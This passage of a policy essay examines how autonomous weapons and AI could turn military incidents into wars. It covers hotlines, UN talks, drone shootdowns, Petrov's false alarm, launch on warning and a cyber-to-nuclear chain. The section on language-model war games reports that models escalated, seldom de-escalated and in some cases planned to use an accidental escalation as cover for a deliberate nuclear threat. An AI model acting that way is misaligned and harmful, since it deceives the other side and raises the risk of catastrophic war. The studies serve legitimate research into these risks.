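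The United States and China have begun to set up such channels. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House said the two countries had agreed on a communication channel for incidents involving "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. They also agreed to a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification, and compares it to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War. That comparison is about right for a hotline, since a government can use one without much trust in the other side.

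Defence officials from the two countries also held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2–3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports no specific agreement from it. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed in November 2023 to restore it but used it little. If one side closes a channel in protest, the channel is least likely to be open in a crisis.

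Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a hotline specifically for military AI incidents because he fears that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene. If they do, the hotline would be too late to stop the exchange, though it might help afterwards. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes a rule that would apply earlier, under which only people could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategic infrastructure. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, neither the US nor the Chinese government has endorsed these ideas. A rule like Sisson's would also be very hard to check from outside, unlike a promise to keep drones 5 km apart.

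A treaty could in principle set the same limits for both sides, so that neither would be at a disadvantage for adopting them first. At a UN conference on conventional weapons in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026.

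Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries favoured adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block any measure. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Supporters could try to write such a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, but it would not cover American or Russian forces, which are among the most likely to face a rival's autonomous weapons in a crisis.

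## Whether an automated incident would grow into a war

A treaty is unlikely to keep American, Chinese and Russian autonomous weapons apart any time soon, so whether an incident grows into a war depends largely on what governments do afterward. Two automated patrols that shoot at each other run out of missiles within seconds. The fight becomes a war only if leaders order further attacks or have already authorized other weapons to join in. Governments have usually held back after accidents, but in nearly all of those cases a person decided whether to shoot back.

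### Accidents that governments let pass

On 9 March 2022, India mistakenly fired a BrahMos missile that flew over Pakistan for less than four minutes before coming down near the town of Mian Channu. The Pakistani air force tracked it. Two days later, India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it and demanded a joint investigation, which it did not get. That August, India dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

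Almost everything about the accident favoured restraint. There was only one missile, it killed nobody, and the border was fairly quiet. Pakistani officers had no standing order to fire back. Under the rule in the earlier border example, Pakistan would have fired three missiles in return, two days before India explained the accident.

Scharre has said that history offers no clear case of an accidental war. Leaders have used incidents as reasons to fight, but it is hard to find a war between two governments that both wanted peace. A modest risk is still consistent with this record. Suppose rivals have had 100 serious military accidents and none led to war. If each had carried a 3% chance of war, there would still have been about a 5% chance of avoiding war in all 100. A 3% risk per accident would be alarming if autonomous forces had several accidents a year.

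### Why a lost drone provokes less than a lost pilot

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. The World (2022) points out that the incident could easily have started a wider war, because the drone was expensive and tensions had been rising since President Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran. Trump said he had called off air strikes ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that they might kill 150 people. An Iranian commander said his forces had also had a crewed American aircraft in range and chose not to fire at it.

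The drone cost $130 million, but Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, which he said made "a big, big difference". When a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor that December, the United States bombed the militia it blamed and, about a week after the attack, killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Other things had happened in between, including an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad, but the contractor's death seems to have mattered more than the loss of the drone.

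In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022) uses these cases in *Wargame of Drones* to introduce what he calls "remote-controlled restraint". He expects the loss of a drone to provoke less retaliation because leaders are less angry and feel less need to weaken the enemy or defend their reputation. A government can also keep quiet about a lost drone more easily than about a dead or captured pilot.

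The Russian cases differ in more ways than the presence of a crew, so Lin-Greenberg tested the idea with war games. He recruited national security professionals, told them that an enemy had shot down an American military aircraft, and asked them to plan a response. He randomly assigned each group a crewed or uncrewed aircraft and kept the rest of the scenario the same. He ran the game several times with different people, then checked the results with a survey experiment on military officers.

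According to MIT News's summary of a Boston Globe report, the players generally felt they had to escalate with force after losing a crewed aircraft but not after losing a drone. The players were professionals who had time to talk through the scenario, so the result is better evidence of how governments would respond than of how software would.

The restraint is also less likely to hold once people are killed. In the earlier border example, both governments could probably accept losing the drones, but probably not a strike that killed the crews of the radars guiding them.

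Drones may also cause more incidents. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make leaders more willing to use force because it seems less risky. Lin-Greenberg accepts in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones make conflict more frequent, but argues that each operation is less likely to escalate. The total risk depends on both the number of clashes and the chance that each one escalates. If drones tripled the first and halved the second, the number of clashes that escalated would rise by half.

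### When governments do not let it pass

Scharre seems right to doubt that a grieving country would believe or forgive an accident, because its government would have little evidence to judge by. A drone leaves the same wreckage whether it malfunctioned or followed orders, and the country that sent it would claim a malfunction either way.

In a war game for RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players had used the systems to make threats, changing how much autonomy the systems had to show resolve. This is a bit like a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The threat is both effective and dangerous because the driver can no longer swerve.

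RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate. If an enemy ship stopped advancing, a captain might guess that its crew wants a way out, while a program might register only that the ship is still in range. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits Lin-Greenberg's results. If a country will tolerate losing its drones, its enemies have less reason to avoid shooting at them.

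This was an exploratory game about weapons that mostly didn't exist, so its outcome depended on what the designers and players assumed those weapons would do. It shows that experienced people could get into this kind of trouble, but not how often they would.

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, used drones against each other in large numbers when they fought in May 2025. In April, gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites that it described as militant camps, and Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian jets. Both sides then sent drones across the border, and by 10 May they were striking each other's air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire that day, after a call between senior officers.

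The two countries went from attacking camps to attacking air bases in four days, with the drone raids in between, so drones did not keep this conflict small. But people had died before the first drone crossed the border, so Lin-Greenberg's argument gives little reason to expect restraint here. Leaders chose the main steps, so it wasn't a flash war, but some decisions about individual weapons were very rushed. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that when a BrahMos was flying towards the Nur Khan air base, the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

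### War games played by language models

The software that fires a drone's missile may be quite simple. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are more likely to matter just after a strike, when staff need a summary of what happened and a list of possible responses. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the worry that defence planners could come to rely on brittle recommendations from systems they can't inspect. Researchers have therefore put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they do.

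*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential simulation in which eight imaginary nations, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. On each turn a nation could send messages and take up to three of 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In a later policy brief, Rivera and colleagues noted that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained with human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer.

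Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, thought the alarm was premature. They rebuilt the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and added an instruction of fewer than 50 words telling each nation to consider ways to calm the situation. The average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and the number of nuclear actions across ten games fell from about six to none. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers also cut the score by nearly half.

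The fix is easy to apply and worth using, but it helps less with a flash war than you might expect from the 57%. All eight nations got the calming instruction, whereas in a real crisis each government writes instructions only for its own systems. Scores also still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly, so the instruction lowered the gain described earlier without clearly bringing it below 1.

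Newer models behaved no better in a more competitive game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Both leaders moved at the same time and could announce one thing and do another. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

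Payne also built in accidents. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was a mistake. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. Some models then planned to exploit the confusion. One reasoned that its accident might give cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent would see both as parts of one strategy. India's government, by contrast, eventually admitted its accident in 2022.

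Two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament resulted from such accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme step short of all-out war, and the game escalated that step to all-out war. The model was cautious in games without a deadline but used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with one. This pattern is worrying because a flash war is a crisis with a very short deadline.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look much milder. It gave eight models 151 written scenarios, half of them about escalation, and asked each model to pick a course of action from a list. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22%, depending on the model.

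Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference in results. Part of the difference arises because a game gives a model repeated chances to choose nuclear use. A model that chose it 2% of the time would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, if its choices were independent. The rest probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models had an opponent, a history of broken promises and a game to win, while Jensen and colleagues asked single questions with no opponent.

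The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A staff officer who asked only once would not see this variation. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies.

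None of these games closely resembles real command. The models played leaders without staff, allies, voters or any fear of dying, and Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. A military would also give a model its own instructions and documents, which could make it more or less likely to escalate. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. In an earlier simulated crisis between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts and found that the models could be more aggressive.

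The games are more useful as a warning about testing, because a model can be restrained in one set-up and reckless in another, so a government can't learn much from a few reassuring trials. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further, arguing that no current method can verify whether an advanced model's military decisions will end in catastrophic escalation. If so, a government would also find it hard to reassure a rival about its model.

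### What Petrov did with a few minutes

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov knew the satellites were new and that new systems often didn't work. Petrov also thought a five-missile attack made no sense, because a country starting a nuclear war would launch everything it could.

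Petrov called the operators of the ground radars, which should have picked up the missiles as they came over the horizon, and they saw nothing. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, and he was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight glinting off clouds for missile launches.

The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, which left time for a second kind of sensor to contradict the first. This is the best real example of why travel time matters. If satellites and radars each gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and their errors were independent, the satellites alone would give a false alarm about every three years, but both would give one on the same night only about once in 2,700 years.

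Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But a program that passed on every alarm would have removed the first person able to stop a false one. Scharre says a modern language model might notice that five missiles is suspiciously few for a surprise attack, but nobody could say how reliably, since there are no real surprise nuclear attacks to test it on.

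The Soviet Union also tried to use a computer to predict an American attack. The system, called VRYAN, took in reports on things like blood stocks and the whereabouts of American leaders. According to Scharre, KGB officers were under pressure to supply reports, so they filled the system with bogus ones. He suggests that it would be safer to use AI in a crisis to list every reason an alarm might be false. An officer could then check whether somebody had loaded a training tape or launched a research rocket.

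### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's missiles land. A country might do this because missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, and it may lose them if it waits.

Suppose an incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites report it after two minutes, officers take eight to check the report and reach the president, and crews need five to receive an order and fire. That leaves the president 15 minutes to decide. A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast might arrive in 12 minutes. Detection, checking and firing would still take 15, so the missile would destroy the silos before the crews could fire, even if the president decided instantly. A government that insisted on launching before the missile hit would have to automate some of the steps or let local commanders decide.

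A country with a secure second-strike capability doesn't need to launch as soon as it gets a warning of attack. Suppose country A has 400 warheads in silos and 400 on submarines that the enemy can't find, while country B has 40 warheads, all in silos. Suppose also that an attack on either country would destroy 90% of its warheads in silos. If each country waited out such an attack, A would still have 440 warheads and B would have four. A can treat the alarm as a possible mistake, since its enemy would face terrible retaliation either way. B may feel that it has to decide at once whether to use its weapons or lose them.

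Even a country with a secure nuclear force may not wait to confirm an attack before it launches. Scharre notes that the United States and Russia both built arsenals meant to survive a first strike, yet still have an incentive to launch on warning, because a large attack would leave them badly weakened. Launching on warning risks responding to a false alarm, and every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false.

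### Whether doubt about survival leads to dangerous automation

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, centres his argument on this difference. He expects that the more confident a country is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, the less likely it is to automate them in dangerous ways. By this reasoning, North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to do so than the United States.

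AI could make such countries feel less secure. Drones, satellites and software that combines their data might track mobile missile launchers, and networks of underwater sensors might follow submarines. Leaders might also fear losing a faster conventional war before they could make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks these fears could push governments towards launch on warning, or towards giving local commanders permission to fire. Missile-warning software is also risky, because engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, and an officer in Petrov's position might trust it too much.

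But Horowitz also gives good reasons to think these fears are exaggerated. Militaries want their weapons to work, and leaders like to keep control of nuclear weapons, so they have little reason to let software they can't test decide when to use them. Tracking is also hard. An attacker would have to find nearly every launcher at once and hit them all before they moved, and searching an ocean for submarines would take a huge number of sensors with better batteries than exist now. AI that recognised a launch sooner could even give leaders more time to think.

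There is hardly any evidence, and he doesn't claim that it settles the matter. He reconciles the two sides by suggesting that both could be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about as much as it deserves. The first period is the most dangerous when nuclear weapons are involved. In the second, officers might ignore software that correctly identifies a false alarm.

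The argument about confidence seems sound, but a country that believes a rival's AI can find its missiles could act hastily even if the missiles are safe. Scharre thinks a disarming first strike is very unlikely to work, yet he suspects that American drones and satellites are part of the reason China has been building so many more nuclear weapons.

Governments' promises offer some reassurance. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Pakistan, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. North Korea and Israel have not. These promises cover the final decision more fully than the software that detects an attack or advises the person deciding, and outsiders can't check whether governments are keeping them.

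The Soviet Union set an awkward precedent with Perimeter, a system built to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. In most accounts that Horowitz cites, Perimeter would contact the general staff after detecting a nuclear attack and, if nobody answered, pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in use. A country with Perimeter could arguably wait before launching, because killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation. But Perimeter would also have treated a broken communications link as a sign that the leaders were dead.

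### From a cyber exchange to a nuclear crisis

A flash war can be dangerous without directly reaching nuclear weapons, because it could lead to a slower war. Ruhl briefly gives the example of a flash cyberwar that accidentally gets into parts of a nuclear command system. The country that owns the system might mistake the intrusion for preparation for a first strike.

| Step | Likely time | What could break the chain |
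|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated defences on two countries' networks attack each other | Seconds | A rule against automatic hacking back, or a limit on the number of counterattacks |
| 2. One attack disables something that nuclear forces also use, such as a satellite link | Seconds | Separate networks for nuclear forces |
| 3. Officers lose warning data or contact with some of their weapons | Minutes | Backup links and other sensors |
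| 4. Leaders suspect that the enemy is blinding them before a first strike | Minutes to hours | A call to the other government, and a search for other signs of an attack |
| 5. They put nuclear forces on alert, and the other side does the same | Hours to days | Measures that protect the weapons without making them quicker to fire |
| 6. A false alarm arrives, and someone has to decide whether to launch | Minutes | A decision to wait for independent confirmation |

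Only the first two steps happen at machine speed, so people would have to prevent them in advance. The second step depends largely on how a country builds its networks. Horowitz thinks that losing a conventional war quickly need not undermine nuclear deterrence, but he makes an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. In those countries, an attack on conventional forces could accidentally damage nuclear ones, and a program that picks its targets by network address would have no information about what a particular computer was for.

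Restraint about cyberattacks could fail at the fourth step. Governments have usually responded to them mildly, but they have little experience with attacks on nuclear command systems during a crisis. Leaders would have reason to suspect that the accident was the start of a first strike, because a country planning one would want to blind its enemy first. Fear of hacking could also lead them to automate decisions, as it did players in the war game by Schneider and colleagues, and that would make the sixth step more dangerous.

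At that point, leaders could still check whether the other side had moved its submarines or sheltered its leaders. A call from the other government would help most if that government had already stopped its cyberattacks, because an apology is hard to believe while the attacks continue.

The chain has six steps, and in quiet times it would probably break before the last one. Suppose that after the first step, each of the other five has a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before. The chance that somebody ends up having to decide on a launch during a false alarm is then one in 100,000. In a severe crisis, fear makes each step more likely. If each chance rises to one in two, the overall chance rises to one in 32. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much a crisis could change the risk.

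The time people have at the last step depends on geography and on what they would lose by waiting. Petrov had about half an hour, while the Pakistani officers watching the BrahMos in May 2025 reportedly had less than a minute. Leaders of neighbours that close could not check a warning before the missile landed, so they would have to decide beforehand to absorb the first hit and then find out what it was.
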